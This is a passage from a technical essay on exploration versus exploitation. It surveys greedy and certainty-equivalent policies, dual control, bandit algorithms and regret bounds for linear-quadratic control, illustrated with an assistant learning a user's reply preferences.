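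The other half covers problems that have a decoy and begin with a warm-up of one trial per option. With some positive probability p, the greedy policy picks the decoy option in every round after the warm-up. Each of those rounds therefore adds at least p(f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)) to expected regret, which grows in proportion to time. The proof combines two independent chance events: the warm-up rewards of all the other options fall close to what the decoy predicts for them, and the decoy option's running average stays close to its true value. It shows that p is at least e^(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)).

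Keskin and Zeevi's trap fits the same definition. Someone acting on an estimate of 1 would add no detail and correctly expect this to be worth nothing, while the best amount would be worth 1.125. But the theorem doesn't cover their model, because the model has infinitely many options. Slivkins and colleagues prove a partial version for infinitely many candidates and finitely many options, but this version leaves some borderline cases undecided.

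### Which problems have decoys?

Slivkins and colleagues look for decoys in several standard types of problem, after rounding the possible values to a grid so that the lists are finite. Almost every linear problem, where an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, has a decoy. Suppose each reply is either brief (+1) or long (−1) and either formal (+1) or casual (−1), and the user's true weights are 0.6 for brevity and 0.2 for formality. The best reply is brief and formal, with a value of 0.8, while a brief and casual reply is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An assistant that estimates the weights as 0.3 and −0.1 recommends brief and casual replies and predicts that they are worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is what it observes. Its weight for brevity is half the true one and its weight for formality has the wrong sign, but these errors cancel out on the only kind of reply it sends.

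This matters for the linear preference models in which acting on the mean loses nothing in a single decision. Linearity makes the mean sufficient for that decision, but it also allows errors in different weights to offset each other.

In Lipschitz problems, the decision maker knows only that similar options have similar values, within a stated limit. Almost any inferior option can be made the center of a decoy by keeping its true value and lowering the values of all the others as far as the limit allows. Almost every instance also has a decoy when rewards follow a polynomial curve, including a simple parabola. For the parabola, the decoy in the proof is the true curve shifted sideways by one grid step and lowered so that its peak lies on the true curve.

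Failure in the theorem's sense can be mild. With a grid step of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, settling on that neighbouring peak loses only 0.01 a round, but it counts as failure because the loss never stops. The same construction works for peaks further away, where the loss is larger.

A greedy policy can do better when the decision maker faces varied situations, because the variety can force it to try different options. Slivkins and colleagues argue that without such variety, greedy choice deserves little credit for its successes. They show that in a self-identifiable problem, regret grows more slowly than time under any policy that avoids options whose values are already established and known to be inferior. A greedy policy therefore keeps regret growth this slow only on problems where almost any sensible policy would.

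### How likely is the assistant to get stuck?

The theorem guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that it could be very low. In the running example with B worth 0.8, K/Γ² is 2/0.36, or about 5.6. If the unstated constant were 1, the lower bound would be e^(−5.6), or about 0.4 per cent.

The actual probability can be far higher. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so suppose the user gives scores with that noise instead of likes and dislikes. In about 38 per cent of runs, the first score for B is below 0.5, so least squares favours the decoy and the assistant picks A forever. More runs get stuck later, when B's average starts above 0.5 but then falls below it.

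The amount of warm-up data matters just as much. Suppose the assistant in the likes-and-dislikes example has to try B a fixed number of times before it starts following its posterior mean. It then picks B as long as the likes outnumber the dislikes, and switches permanently to A as soon as they don't. If B is worth 0.8, the probability that it ends up choosing A is 40 per cent after one compulsory trial, about 12 per cent after five and about 4 per cent after ten. Slivkins and colleagues count a policy as failing if its regret grows in proportion to time for some amount of warm-up data, which leaves open how it would do with more.

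A fixed number of trials never removes the risk completely. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, prove this for a policy that starts with k trials of each of two options and then re-estimates each option in every round from a random resample of its past rewards. If all k trials of the better option return 0, every resample returns 0 as well, so the added randomness doesn't help. Expected regret after n rounds is at least

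0.5(1 − μ)^k Δ(n − k)

where μ is the better option's chance of a reward and Δ is the gap between the options. With μ = 0.8 and Δ = 0.3, this is 0.03 a round after one trial of each option and about 0.00005 after five. More trials reduce the rate of loss very quickly, but the total still grows in proportion to n.

Compulsory trials can also leave a user worse off. If B is worth only 0.2 to the user, ten trials of B lose 3 in total. An assistant that chose to run these trials to learn from them would no longer be simply following its estimate.

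## How does a policy hedge while it learns?

The exact way to hedge is to treat the assistant's belief as part of its situation, since its actions change what it will believe later. Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards from the last round. If V_n(b) is the most that the assistant can expect to earn in n remaining rounds when its belief is b, then

V_n(b) = max over actions a of { r(a, b) + E[V_{n−1}(b′)] }

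Here r(a, b) is the expected immediate reward of action a, and b′ is the belief after the user's feedback. A policy that freezes its belief replaces b′ with b, which removes any reason to probe. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Bayesian reinforcement learning uses the construction Feldbaum introduced as dual control.

### The running example, solved exactly

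In the running example, A is worth 0.5, and the belief is the probability that B is worth 0.8 rather than 0.2. This probability starts at 0.4. After one trial of B, a "like" raises it to 0.73 and a "dislike" lowers it to 0.14.

With one round left, the assistant should pick A. With two, trying B first lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.06. B has a 0.44 chance of getting a "like", after which it is better than A by about 0.136 in the second round. The expected gain is 0.44 × 0.136, or about 0.06, so trying B first and picking A twice are both worth 1.00.

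A third round tips the balance. After a "like", the assistant picks B again. If the second response is also a "like", B's expected value rises to 0.75 and the assistant stays with it. If it is a "dislike", the two responses cancel, the belief returns to 0.4, and the assistant finishes with A. The last two rounds are therefore worth about 1.29 after an initial "like", compared with 1.00 after a "dislike", when the assistant picks A twice. Trying B first is worth

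0.44 + 0.44 × 1.29 + 0.56 × 1.00 ≈ 1.57

while always choosing A is worth 1.50. Delaying the trial by one round loses the whole gain, because only two rounds would remain.

With ten rounds, the best plan is worth about 5.65. Always choosing A is worth 5.00, and an assistant that knew B's value from the start would expect 6.20. The assistant should also tolerate more bad results from B when more rounds remain. After a single "dislike", a second trial of B is worthwhile only if at least 13 rounds remain.

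### Why larger problems defeat the exact method

The example is easy because the belief depends only on the number of likes minus dislikes. If the assistant had to keep separate counts of likes and dislikes for each of ten unfamiliar options, there would be more than 10²¹ possible sets of counts after a hundred rounds. A theorem by the statistician John Gittins reduces this to a separate calculation for each option, but it requires independent options and a particular kind of discounting of future rewards. It doesn't cover preference models in which feedback on one reply also changes the estimates for others. Much of bandit theory avoids the exact calculation. For example, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) covers about a dozen lines of research but leaves dynamic-programming models to other books.

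The problem is harder still when the unknown weights can take any value. Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* numerically solves a problem with two unknown parameters. The belief about them consists of five numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. A belief about ten weights would take 65 numbers, and a grid with only ten values for each number would have 10⁶⁵ points.

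Even one unknown multiplier can rule out an exact formula. Klenske and Hennig consider a system whose deviation from its target is x, and which moves according to

next x = ax + bu + noise

where u is the controller's push, a is known and b isn't. With two steps left, the best second push depends on how the first one changed the belief about b. That makes it a complicated ratio of polynomials in the first push and b, and the expected cost has no closed form. Klenske and Hennig estimate it by simulating many possible values of b and the noise. They know of no successful use of this approach over longer horizons when the state is continuous.

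### Caution without probing

Planning only one round ahead avoids this difficulty, but the resulting policy can only be cautious, like Åström's controller. For any target y*, if the response to an action x is θx and θ has mean m and standard deviation s, minimising the expected squared miss, (y* − mx)² + s²x², gives

x = y* · m/(m² + s²)

Economists associate this result with William Brainard, who applied it to economic policy in the 1960s. The cautious action equals the certainty-equivalent action, y*/m, multiplied by 1/(1 + s²/m²). With m = 1 and s = 0.5, that factor is 0.8. For a target of 1, caution reduces the expected squared miss from 0.25 to 0.20, but the assistant then expects an average response of only 0.8.

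Uncertainty can also justify a stronger action. *Monetary policy with uncertain parameters* shows that a central bank may need to respond more aggressively when it doesn't know how persistent inflation is. In a two-period example, an unknown multiplier carries today's remaining deviation into tomorrow, so shrinking the deviation now leaves less for the multiplier to act on. Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared deviations in both periods plus the square of today's push. The best push cancels two-thirds of the deviation if the multiplier is known to be 1, and three-quarters if its mean and variance are both 1.

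When the uncertainty is about the effect of the action itself, caution can slow learning. In Klenske and Hennig's system, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of b, U the weight on the squared push in the cost, and Q the variance of the noise. The certainty-equivalent push is −aμx/(U + μ²), and the cautious one is −aμx/(U + μ² + σ²). After a push u, the variance of b falls to

σ²Q/(u²σ² + Q)

so a small push leaves most of the uncertainty in place. Take a, μ, U and x all equal to 1, σ² = 10 and Q = 0.1. The certainty-equivalent controller pushes by 0.5 and reduces the variance from 10 to about 0.4. The cautious controller pushes by only 0.08 and reduces it to 5.9. If the variance starts at 100, the certainty-equivalent push still brings it down to 0.4, but the cautious push leaves it at 91.

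Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. A controller that knows little acts cautiously, so it learns little and stays cautious. In the limit of very large uncertainty, it neither acts nor learns. With finite uncertainty, it still learns something from every push, and it pushes harder if the deviation grows. The danger for an assistant is greatest when inaction seems acceptable. For example, an assistant that is very unsure how a user will take jokes will make almost none, so it will learn almost nothing about whether the user likes them.

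In Klenske and Hennig's simulation of this problem, a controller that looks two steps ahead minimizes its expected cost by pushing in either direction rather than not pushing at all. The first push adds some cost, but it improves the second push by enough to lower the total.

### Cheaper ways to probe

Practical schemes replace the full look-ahead with a simpler rule. Over a hundred rounds of the running example, always choosing A yields 50 and knowing B's value in advance yields 62 on average, so probing could gain at most 12.

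**Added random variation.** The assistant picks the option with the highest estimated value, except that with some small probability, say 0.1, it picks at random. This requires only a point estimate. But half of the random picks go to A, where there is nothing to learn, so the assistant takes 20 rounds on average to try B for the first time. If B is worth 0.8, the assistant loses about 5.7 in value while it waits. If B is worth 0.2, it loses an average of 0.015 a round for as long as the random picks continue, so designers usually make them rarer over time.

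When the action is a number, the assistant can add a small random amount to it. In Keskin and Zeevi's model, a certainty-equivalent assistant can get stuck adding no detail. Randomly adding or removing 0.3 units of detail each round would keep it learning, but would lower the average payoff by 0.045 a round. At their noise level, the typical error in the estimate would still take about 400 rounds to fall to half a unit.

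In a **scheduled experiment**, the assistant tries B a fixed number of times, then commits to whichever option looks better. To choose that number, it needs to know roughly how many rounds there will be. For a hundred rounds, the best schedule has nine trials and is worth about 59.8. For ten rounds, it has one trial and is worth 5.48, slightly less than the exact plan's 5.65. This method wastes trials because the assistant ignores the results until the schedule ends. After five straight dislikes, the probability that B is good is below 0.1 per cent, but the nine-trial schedule still requires four more trials.

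Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, divide the available time into two periods and design one controller for each. The first controller's actions affect both its own costs and the data available for designing the second, so the method minimises the estimated total cost over both periods. It directs exploration at the parameters whose uncertainty most hinders good control. Both controllers must also keep the system stable for every parameter value in a region that contains the true value with high probability, which limits how risky an experiment can be.

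With **upper confidence bounds**, the assistant scores each option by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest score. The margin shrinks as the assistant tries the option more often. A common margin is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the assistant has tried the option. The assistant needs these counts and a valid margin, but no prior.

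In the running example, that margin keeps the assistant on the worse option for most of the first hundred rounds if B is worth 0.2. A needs no margin because its value is known, but B's score typically stays above 0.5 until its margin falls below 0.3, which takes more than a hundred trials. A margin that uses the list of candidate values does much better. Suppose the assistant scores B at 0.8 until the probability of that value drops below 5 per cent, which happens once dislikes outnumber likes by two. If B is bad, the assistant drops it after 3.3 trials on average and loses about 1 in total. If B is good, the assistant still has a 1 in 16 chance of dropping it permanently. To remove that risk, the 5 per cent limit would have to fall over time.

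In **Thompson sampling**, the assistant draws one value of θ at random from its posterior, acts as if that value were true, updates the posterior and draws again. In the running example, it picks B with probability 0.4 in the first round. If it tries B, the probability that it picks B again is 0.73 after a "like" and 0.14 after a "dislike". The assistant must be able to sample from its posterior. It explores less as evidence accumulates, with no schedule or margin to tune.

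However, Thompson sampling's probability of exploring doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. In a single round, it would still pick B 40 per cent of the time, even though there would be no later round in which to use the feedback. Over three rounds, it is worth about 1.49, slightly less than always choosing A. Over four rounds, it is worth 2.01, compared with 2.00 for always choosing A and 2.14 for the exact plan.

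**Cost-biased estimation.** P. R. Kumar and Arthur Becker proposed this method in the early 1980s. It follows an estimate, but deliberately tilts the estimate towards optimism. At each round the assistant scores every candidate θ by

log-likelihood of the data under θ + w(t) × best average payoff possible under θ

and acts as if the candidate with the highest score were true. The weight w(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than t.

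The method works because the best payoff possible under a decoy is always below the best one truly available. If the data can't distinguish a decoy from the truth, even a slight bias towards candidates with higher best payoffs favours the truth. In the running example, trying only A leaves the candidates 0.8 and 0.2 for B equally likely on the data. The bias breaks the tie in favour of 0.8, so the assistant tries B. If B's true value is 0.2, each trial adds about 0.83 on average to the log-likelihood advantage of 0.2 over 0.8. The bias favours 0.8 by only 0.3 × w(t), since the best payoffs under the two candidates are 0.8 and 0.5. With w(t) = √t, the assistant tries B about 11 times in a thousand rounds and loses about 3.4.

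The assistant has to work out the best payoff under every candidate, which can be hard when θ has many dimensions. It also keeps returning to attractive but unlikely candidates as w(t) grows, even when little time remains to benefit from them.

Klenske and Hennig revive an approximate dual control method that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. The controller plans a path as if its estimate were true, then estimates how much the remaining uncertainty will add to the loss along that path, allowing for the data it is likely to collect. It repeats both calculations in simulation for many values of its current action and uses the value with the lowest total loss.

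A dual controller has the advantage of choosing when to learn and what to learn about. In one of Klenske and Hennig's simulations, a cart on an uneven track must first stay still and later move precisely, with several steps in between when its position doesn't matter. The certainty-equivalent controller reaches the final phase with a poor model of the track because it has hardly moved. A controller that receives a bonus for reducing uncertainty explores from the start, when it should stay still. The dual controller waits to explore until the cart's position doesn't matter. In another simulation, only one of two unknown features of the track affects the later task. The controller with the bonus sometimes explores the irrelevant feature, but the dual controller ignores it.

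Klenske and Hennig ran each experiment 50 times and recorded the average cost:

| Task | True parameters known | Certainty-equivalent | Exploration bonus | Approximate dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart with a free period | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart with an irrelevant feature | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart whose model allows for drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

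The dual controller had the lowest cost of the three learning controllers in every task, but only its advantage in the free-period task is large compared with the variation between runs. It removed about 72 per cent of the certainty-equivalent controller's excess cost in that task, and 16 and 13 per cent in the last two. Klenske and Hennig chose these simple tasks to display the method's strengths, so the averages probably overstate its advantage. The exploration bonus did worse than no deliberate exploration in all four tasks. It performed very badly in the drift task because the controller kept exploring to refresh its knowledge when errors were heavily penalised.

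The method needs a model of how future data will change the controller's beliefs, and it takes a lot of computation, especially with many unknowns. To simplify planning, it also assumes that new data will shrink the variance of the estimate but leave the mean unchanged. This shortcut works when variance itself raises the expected loss, but not in the choice between A and B, where the whole benefit of a trial comes from the chance that B's mean will move above 0.5. The method would therefore assign no value to trying B.

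### What experimenting was worth in two economic models

Wieland's simplest model puts the certainty-equivalent, cautious and experimenting policies side by side. A decision maker chooses x to bring an outcome y as close as possible to zero, and knows that one of two lines describes the relation between them:

y = 4 − x + noise, or y = −1 + x + noise

The noise has variance 1. The best x is 4 if the downward line is correct and 1 if the upward line is. The lines cross at x = 2.5, where both predict an outcome of 1.5, so choosing 2.5 gives no information about which line is correct.

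Suppose the decision maker gives the downward line a probability of 0.51. The table compares three choices, leaving out the noise, which adds 1 to every expected loss:

| Policy | x | Expected squared miss now | Gap between the lines' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent, using the average intercept and slope | 77.5 | about 5,600 | 150 |
| Cautious, minimising this round's expected loss | 2.53 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
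| Experimenting, using the likelier line's best x | 4 | 4.41 | 3 |

The average slope is only −0.02, so the certainty-equivalent policy needs an enormous x to bring the predicted outcome to zero. It would identify the correct line immediately, but with a huge loss. This is an extreme case, but it fits Wieland's remark that certainty-equivalent rules produce much more variable results in the early periods than either of the other policies. The cautious policy has the lowest immediate loss and learns almost nothing. Choosing x = 4 raises the first-round loss by 2.16 but separates the predictions by three standard deviations of the noise. Identifying the correct line then reduces the loss by up to 2.25 in every later round. With Wieland's discount factor of 0.75, all later rounds together count as much as three undiscounted ones, so the total reduction could reach 6.75.

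Wieland finds the same pattern when the intercept and slope can take any values. For one belief, the cautious policy chooses x = 1, an action whose results would never correct the belief if it were wrong. The optimal policy chooses 2.545 for the same belief. In a simulated run where the correct action was 4, the cautious policy stayed near 1.4 for almost 40 periods and left the outcome about 2.6 above its target. The optimal policy settled near 4 after a brief period of experimentation. In *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, Wieland (1999) similarly concludes that a central bank that separated learning from control after German reunification could leave inflation too high for a long time.

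The central bank that Cogley and colleagues studied gained much less from experimenting. It had to learn whether planned inflation lowers unemployment. Starting from equal odds, with unemployment at its natural rate, the bank took a median of 39 quarters to become nearly certain of a real effect if it experimented, and 45 if it didn't. When there was no effect, the medians were 87 and 93 quarters. Across all the starting conditions, experimenting shortened the wait by about 10 per cent, or two years. It improved the bank's overall objective by well under 1 per cent of its total expected loss.

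The two results differ mainly because of how much each policy learns without deliberate experiments. Wieland's cautious decision maker settles where the rival lines make the same prediction. The bank in the other model moves inflation in response to unemployment for ordinary policy reasons, and random shocks move it further, so the data gradually separate the two theories anyway. Cogley and colleagues tested this by raising the weight on inflation in the bank's loss. When the weight rose from 0.1 to 1, ordinary policy varied inflation less, and deliberate experiments became more valuable. At a weight of 16, experiments became less valuable again, because the bank kept planned inflation extremely low whether or not it experimented.

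Experimenting can noticeably affect one outcome even when the overall gain is small. When planned inflation had no effect on unemployment, average inflation over ten years was in some cases about 40 per cent higher if the bank did not experiment, because it took longer to abandon a useless policy. Cogley and colleagues warn that their figures describe the best possible experiment, which is hard to find. Many other experiments would leave the bank worse off than not experimenting.

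## When does following the estimate do as well as hedging?

Following an estimate loses little when small errors reduce the payoff only slightly and ordinary use keeps correcting them. In many control problems, the payoff is almost flat around the best action, so the loss grows with the square of the error.

In Klenske and Hennig's one-variable system, a push u moves the deviation x to ax + bu + noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the loss each round is x² + u². The best rule makes the push a fixed multiple of the deviation, u = Kx. If a and b are both 1, the best K is about −0.618 and the average loss is about 1.618 a round. An error of 0.1 in K adds about 0.03 to that loss, and an error of 0.01 adds about 0.0003.

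Mania, Tu and Recht prove this for linear systems of any size with a quadratic cost in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). If the estimated system is within ε of the true one, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's average cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². This is because a small error in the estimated system produces a proportionally small error in K, and the extra cost is quadratic in the error in K. Since N observations typically leave an error of about 1/√N, the extra cost per round falls in proportion to 1/N.

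Mania and colleagues compare this with a hedging policy that Dean and others had designed to work for any system close to the estimate. The guaranteed bound on that robust controller's extra loss shrinks only in proportion to ε, so certainty equivalence does better once the estimate is good. When the estimate is poor, the robust controller does better, because it's guaranteed to keep the system stable at much larger values of ε. In the one-variable system, any K above 0 or below −2 makes the deviation grow from round to round and the loss unlimited, so the quadratic rule holds only near the optimum.

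### Paying for information with noise

The 1/N rate assumes that the data identify everything needed to choose the control. But if the controller always pushes by Kx, the next deviation is (a + bK)x plus noise, so the data identify only the sum a + bK.

Suppose again that a and b are both 1, but the controller estimates them as 1.77 and 2. The best K for those estimates is about −0.77, and with that K the estimates imply that 0.23 of each deviation will carry over to the next round. The true fraction is also 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, so the estimates are a decoy. A controller that settles on them has a loss about 4 per cent higher than necessary in every round.

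Adding a random amount with variance v to each push separates a from b. After T rounds, the squared error in the estimate is about 1/(vT), and so is the loss per round from using the wrong K. Over T rounds that loss comes to 1/v. The noise itself costs about v a round, or Tv in total. Leaving out constants, regret is therefore about

1/v + T·v

which is smallest when v = 1/√T, where each term equals √T. For 10,000 rounds, the best variance is 0.01 and each term is 100. With ten times as much noise, or a tenth as much, one of the two terms rises to 1,000.

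Dean and others had earlier obtained regret of order T^(2/3) with the same kind of noise. They used the robust controller, whose guaranteed loss is proportional to the error itself, so the first term becomes T × 1/√(vT), or √(T/v). Setting this equal to Tv gives v = T^(−1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, each term is about 464. The improvement to √T came entirely from the tighter bound on the loss from estimation error. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and others with first observing that certainty equivalence plus noise achieves √T regret.

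Cleverer exploration can't generally reduce regret below order √T. Many simpler learning problems with curved losses allow regret of order log T, and Faradonbeh and others had conjectured the same for this problem, which is usually called LQR (linear-quadratic regulator). Simchowitz and Foster (2020) disprove the conjecture in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. They show that for almost any system and any policy, including optimistic policies and Thompson sampling, there is a nearby system on which the policy's regret is at least of order √T.

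The argument uses pairs of systems that look the same when controlled well. A system with a = 1.062 and b = 1.1 has the same a + bK as the original when K is −0.618, but its own best K is about −0.639. If two such systems differ by Δ, a policy that can't distinguish them loses about Δ² a round on at least one of them, or TΔ² over T rounds. To distinguish them, it has to depart from its usual pushes, which adds a total loss of about 1/Δ². The hardest case is Δ = T^(−1/4), where both losses are about √T.

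Simchowitz and Foster also prove that, with d_u inputs and d_x state variables, certainty equivalence with added noise has regret of order √(d_u² d_x T), up to logarithmic factors, and that no policy can improve on that order. The algorithm re-estimates the system after periods that double in length, and the variance of the noise in each period is proportional to one over the square root of the period's length.

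Researchers call this algorithm certainty-equivalent, but it keeps probing for as long as it runs. Its success is evidence that the crudest form of probing can match the most sophisticated in this problem, but it isn't evidence for following the estimate alone. The algorithm also starts with a controller that stabilises the true system, and uses it until its estimates are reliable. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, note that not every analysis requires such a controller, but it is a common assumption. An assistant in the same position would need default behaviour that the user already finds tolerable.

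### Errors that don't need correcting

A controller can stop exploring if b is known, because ordinary control reveals a + bK, which is enough to work out a. It can also stop if a is known and K isn't zero, because the same sum then gives b. In both cases, regret can grow as slowly as a power of log T.

Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show that a controller can sometimes do this well without ever learning a and b. In their simplest example, a one-variable system, there is no penalty for pushing, so the penalty each round is just x². The best rule then cancels the whole deviation, which requires K = −a/b. Doubling both a and b leaves this ratio unchanged, so a controller that estimates both as 2 when both are 1 still uses the right K.

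Without the penalty on control, the data expose the false estimate. A controller that believes a is 1.77 and b is 2 now chooses K = −0.885 and expects none of the deviation to carry over. In the true system, a fraction 0.115 of it does, which contradicts the belief. More generally, a certainty-equivalent controller in this problem always predicts that a + bK is zero. If the data agree, K equals −a/b for the true a and b, which is the correct choice.

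*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) introduced the general condition behind this example. Some parameter errors are invisible, meaning they don't change the data produced under the optimal rule. Controller identifiability holds if no invisible error has a first-order effect on the optimal rule. The condition requires only that the controller be able to learn what to do, even if it can't learn how the whole system works.

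Liu's illustration has two state variables and a penalty for pushing, and only the first variable carries over from one round to the next. The controller may be unsure whether its push also affects the second variable. In one version, this effect exactly offsets another unknown effect under the optimal rule, and the best push is the same however large the effect on the second variable is. In another version, the controller is unsure how strongly its push affects the first variable. An error about that strength can be just as hard to detect, but it changes the best push.

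Liu proves that this distinction determines how fast regret grows in small neighbourhoods around a known model. The neighbourhoods shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), the scale of the hardest case above. If controller identifiability holds at the known model, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order log T, or bounded if small changes in the parameters have no first-order effect on the best rule. If identifiability fails, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order √T. The policy that achieves log T is certainty-equivalent, but it estimates only the visible part of the parameters and leaves the invisible part at its starting value.

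The condition is hard to meet when pushing is penalized. Liu shows that, in that case, if every part of the state carries over in some form, all the unknown parameters must be visible under optimal control. The one-variable system does not meet this requirement when both a and b are unknown. Vignola and colleagues therefore extend the condition to problems where some or all pushes carry no penalty.

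A certainty-equivalent controller provably has expected regret of at most C log²(5T) after T rounds whenever controller identifiability holds at the true system. The constant C depends on the system but not on T. If the constants were both 1, the bound after a million rounds would be about 240, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The algorithm behind this theorem starts by exploring. It runs a known stabilising controller with added noise for a number of rounds proportional to log T. It then follows its estimate without added noise, but returns permanently to the original controller if the estimated system has no stable solution, the proposed K is too large or the state moves too far from the target. These checks matter because the theorem bounds an average. If the warm-up left a bad estimate with a fixed probability of, say, 1 per cent, those cases would add a loss proportional to T to that average.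 The algorithm reduces the probability to at most 1/T² by making the warm-up longer when T is larger, so it needs to know T in advance.

Vignola and colleagues also show that free pushes aren't enough by themselves. In their counterexample, a push has a known effect on one variable and an effect θ on another, where θ is small and its sign is unknown. The best controller makes small pushes whose direction depends on the sign of θ, but small pushes reveal little about that sign. The worst-case expected regret over this family is at least

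(0.00036/(1 + r))√T − 2.4

where r is the charge for pushing. The bound says nothing about short runs, since it stays below zero for about the first 44 million rounds even when r is zero. What it rules out is a log² T guarantee with one constant for the whole family. For every non-zero θ the earlier theorem still applies, but its constant C grows without limit as θ approaches zero.

Vignola and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart. The controller chose the force on the cart, and the objective didn't penalise using more force. One learner knew the length of the pole, which fixes the ratio between the force's effect on the cart and its effect on the pole, so it had to estimate only the overall strength. Another estimated the two effects separately. Over 100 runs of 700,000 steps, the first learner's regret was consistent with the log² T theorem, while the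 second's grew visibly faster. The result supports the theory, though in a mild setting. The simulation used the linearised equations, and the theory's constants were so conservative that the researchers set the warm-up to 2,000 steps by hand. The learners never triggered the fallback checks, so the experiment didn't test those checks.

Assuming a length for the pole helps only if that length is right. Lee and colleagues study controllers that rely on an approximate description of how a system can vary, perhaps learned from similar systems. Such a description leaves fewer numbers to estimate, which speeds up early learning. But if it can't represent the true system, the estimates stay wrong however much data arrives. The bound on regret then includes a term proportional to √d × T, where d measures the mismatch between the assumed structure and the true one. If the mismatch is small, this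 term adds little in a short run, but it eventually dominates the bound in a long one. An assistant that assumes the wrong list of things a user could care about would have the same problem.

### Users who provide the variety

A system that serves many different people may get enough exploration without deliberately experimenting. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a decision maker who sees a list of features X for each new person before choosing an option for them. Option i is worth X·β_i to that person, a weighted sum of their features with unknown weights β_i. The greedy policy estimates each option's weights by least squares from the people who received it, then gives each new person the option with the higher estimated value.

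Suppose a single feature X is +1 for users who want short replies and −1 for users who want long ones, with equal numbers of each. Two reply styles are worth β₁X and β₂X. The policy gives the style with the larger estimated β to the first group and the other style to the second. If the estimates are in the wrong order, both groups get the wrong style, but the policy still tries both styles about equally often. Each rating provides information about one of the βs, so the policy soon corrects the order.

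The general condition is covariate diversity. It requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every direction w, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ · 1{X·w ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. In words, the people for whom an option looks better must always vary in every feature, whatever the current estimates are. The policy then keeps collecting enough data to estimate all the weights of both options. Under this condition, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's regret with two options is of order log T, which no policy can improve on.

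The quadratic rule also holds in the proof, even though the choice is now between separate options. An estimation error of size e changes the decision only for people whose two options differ in value by roughly e or less. Bastani and colleagues assume that the share of such people is at most proportional to e. Each of these people loses at most about e, so the average loss across everyone is at most about e². If many people are almost indifferent, this assumption fails and regret can grow as fast as √T.

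Covariate diversity excludes some ordinary situations, including the running example. To represent an option that is better for everyone by a fixed amount, the model needs a feature that equals 1 for every person, which covariate diversity rules out. With such a feature, the estimates can rank that option last for everyone, and the system then stops trying it. The theorem also assumes that the same feature weights apply to all users. If two users with identical features want different things, serving one reveals little about the other.

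With more than two options, the greedy policy reaches the best rate only with some probability, because an option that never looks best for anyone stops being chosen. Bastani and colleagues propose a compromise, Greedy-First. It follows the estimates while checking whether each option's data are varied enough for the estimates to converge at the right speed, and switches to a standard exploring policy only if they aren't. This would suit medical decisions, where it may be unethical to give a patient a treatment other than the one that looks best.

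They also report results from two later papers. Kannan and others add random noise to features that an adversary has chosen for each person, and find that the greedy policy can reach the best rate even when the noise is small. Bietti and others compared bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets from fields such as medicine and language. The greedy policy had lower regret than a wide range of the alternatives on more than 400 of them. That is strong evidence that natural variety is common, though the count doesn't show how much worse the greedy policy did on the other datasets.

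A policy with the best worst-case regret rate can still do much worse than other policies on a particular problem. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) therefore compares policies on the same problem. When the features are diverse enough, the greedy policy's average regret under the prior grows at almost the best rate any algorithm could achieve on that problem.

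### When good options are plentiful

Following the estimate can also work for a single user if many of the options are good. The assistant may give up on one good option after some bad luck, but it's likely to find another.

The running example shows this if A's value drops from 0.5 to 0.43 and a collection of untried options replaces B. Each option independently has a 0.4 chance of being worth 0.8 and is otherwise worth 0.2. An untried option has an expected value of 0.44, so a certainty-equivalent assistant now tries one. It stays with that option until the option has more dislikes than likes, which lowers the option's expected value to 0.29. The assistant then tries another untried option, or returns to A if none are left.

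The assistant leaves a bad option after 1.7 trials on average, which adds about 1 to its regret. It leaves a good option for the same reason with probability 0.25, so each new option has a 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 chance of being one that it keeps permanently. If there are always new options to try, the assistant tries an average of two bad ones before it settles on a good one, so its total expected regret is about 2, however many rounds follow.

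With a limited supply of options, the assistant may abandon every good one and end up with A. The probability of this is 0.7ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ for n options, because the assistant abandons any given option with probability 0.7 and each option is bad with probability 0.6. That is 10 per cent for one option, 2.2 per cent for ten and less than 0.1 per cent for twenty.

This helps only if good options are common. If only one in a hundred were worth 0.8 and there were no A to fall back on, an assistant with an unlimited supply would try about 132 bad options before settling on one, and would lose about 132 in total value. If A were worth 0.5 again, the assistant would try nothing new, because even with a thousand untried options, each would have an expected value of 0.44.

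### Ignoring that beliefs will change

Sometimes a decision maker gets the same feedback whatever they do, so probing gains nothing. In their 2008 paper on anticipated utility, Cogley and Sargent study this case with consumers who save against an uncertain income without knowing the probabilities that govern it. How much they save doesn't affect what they learn about their income.

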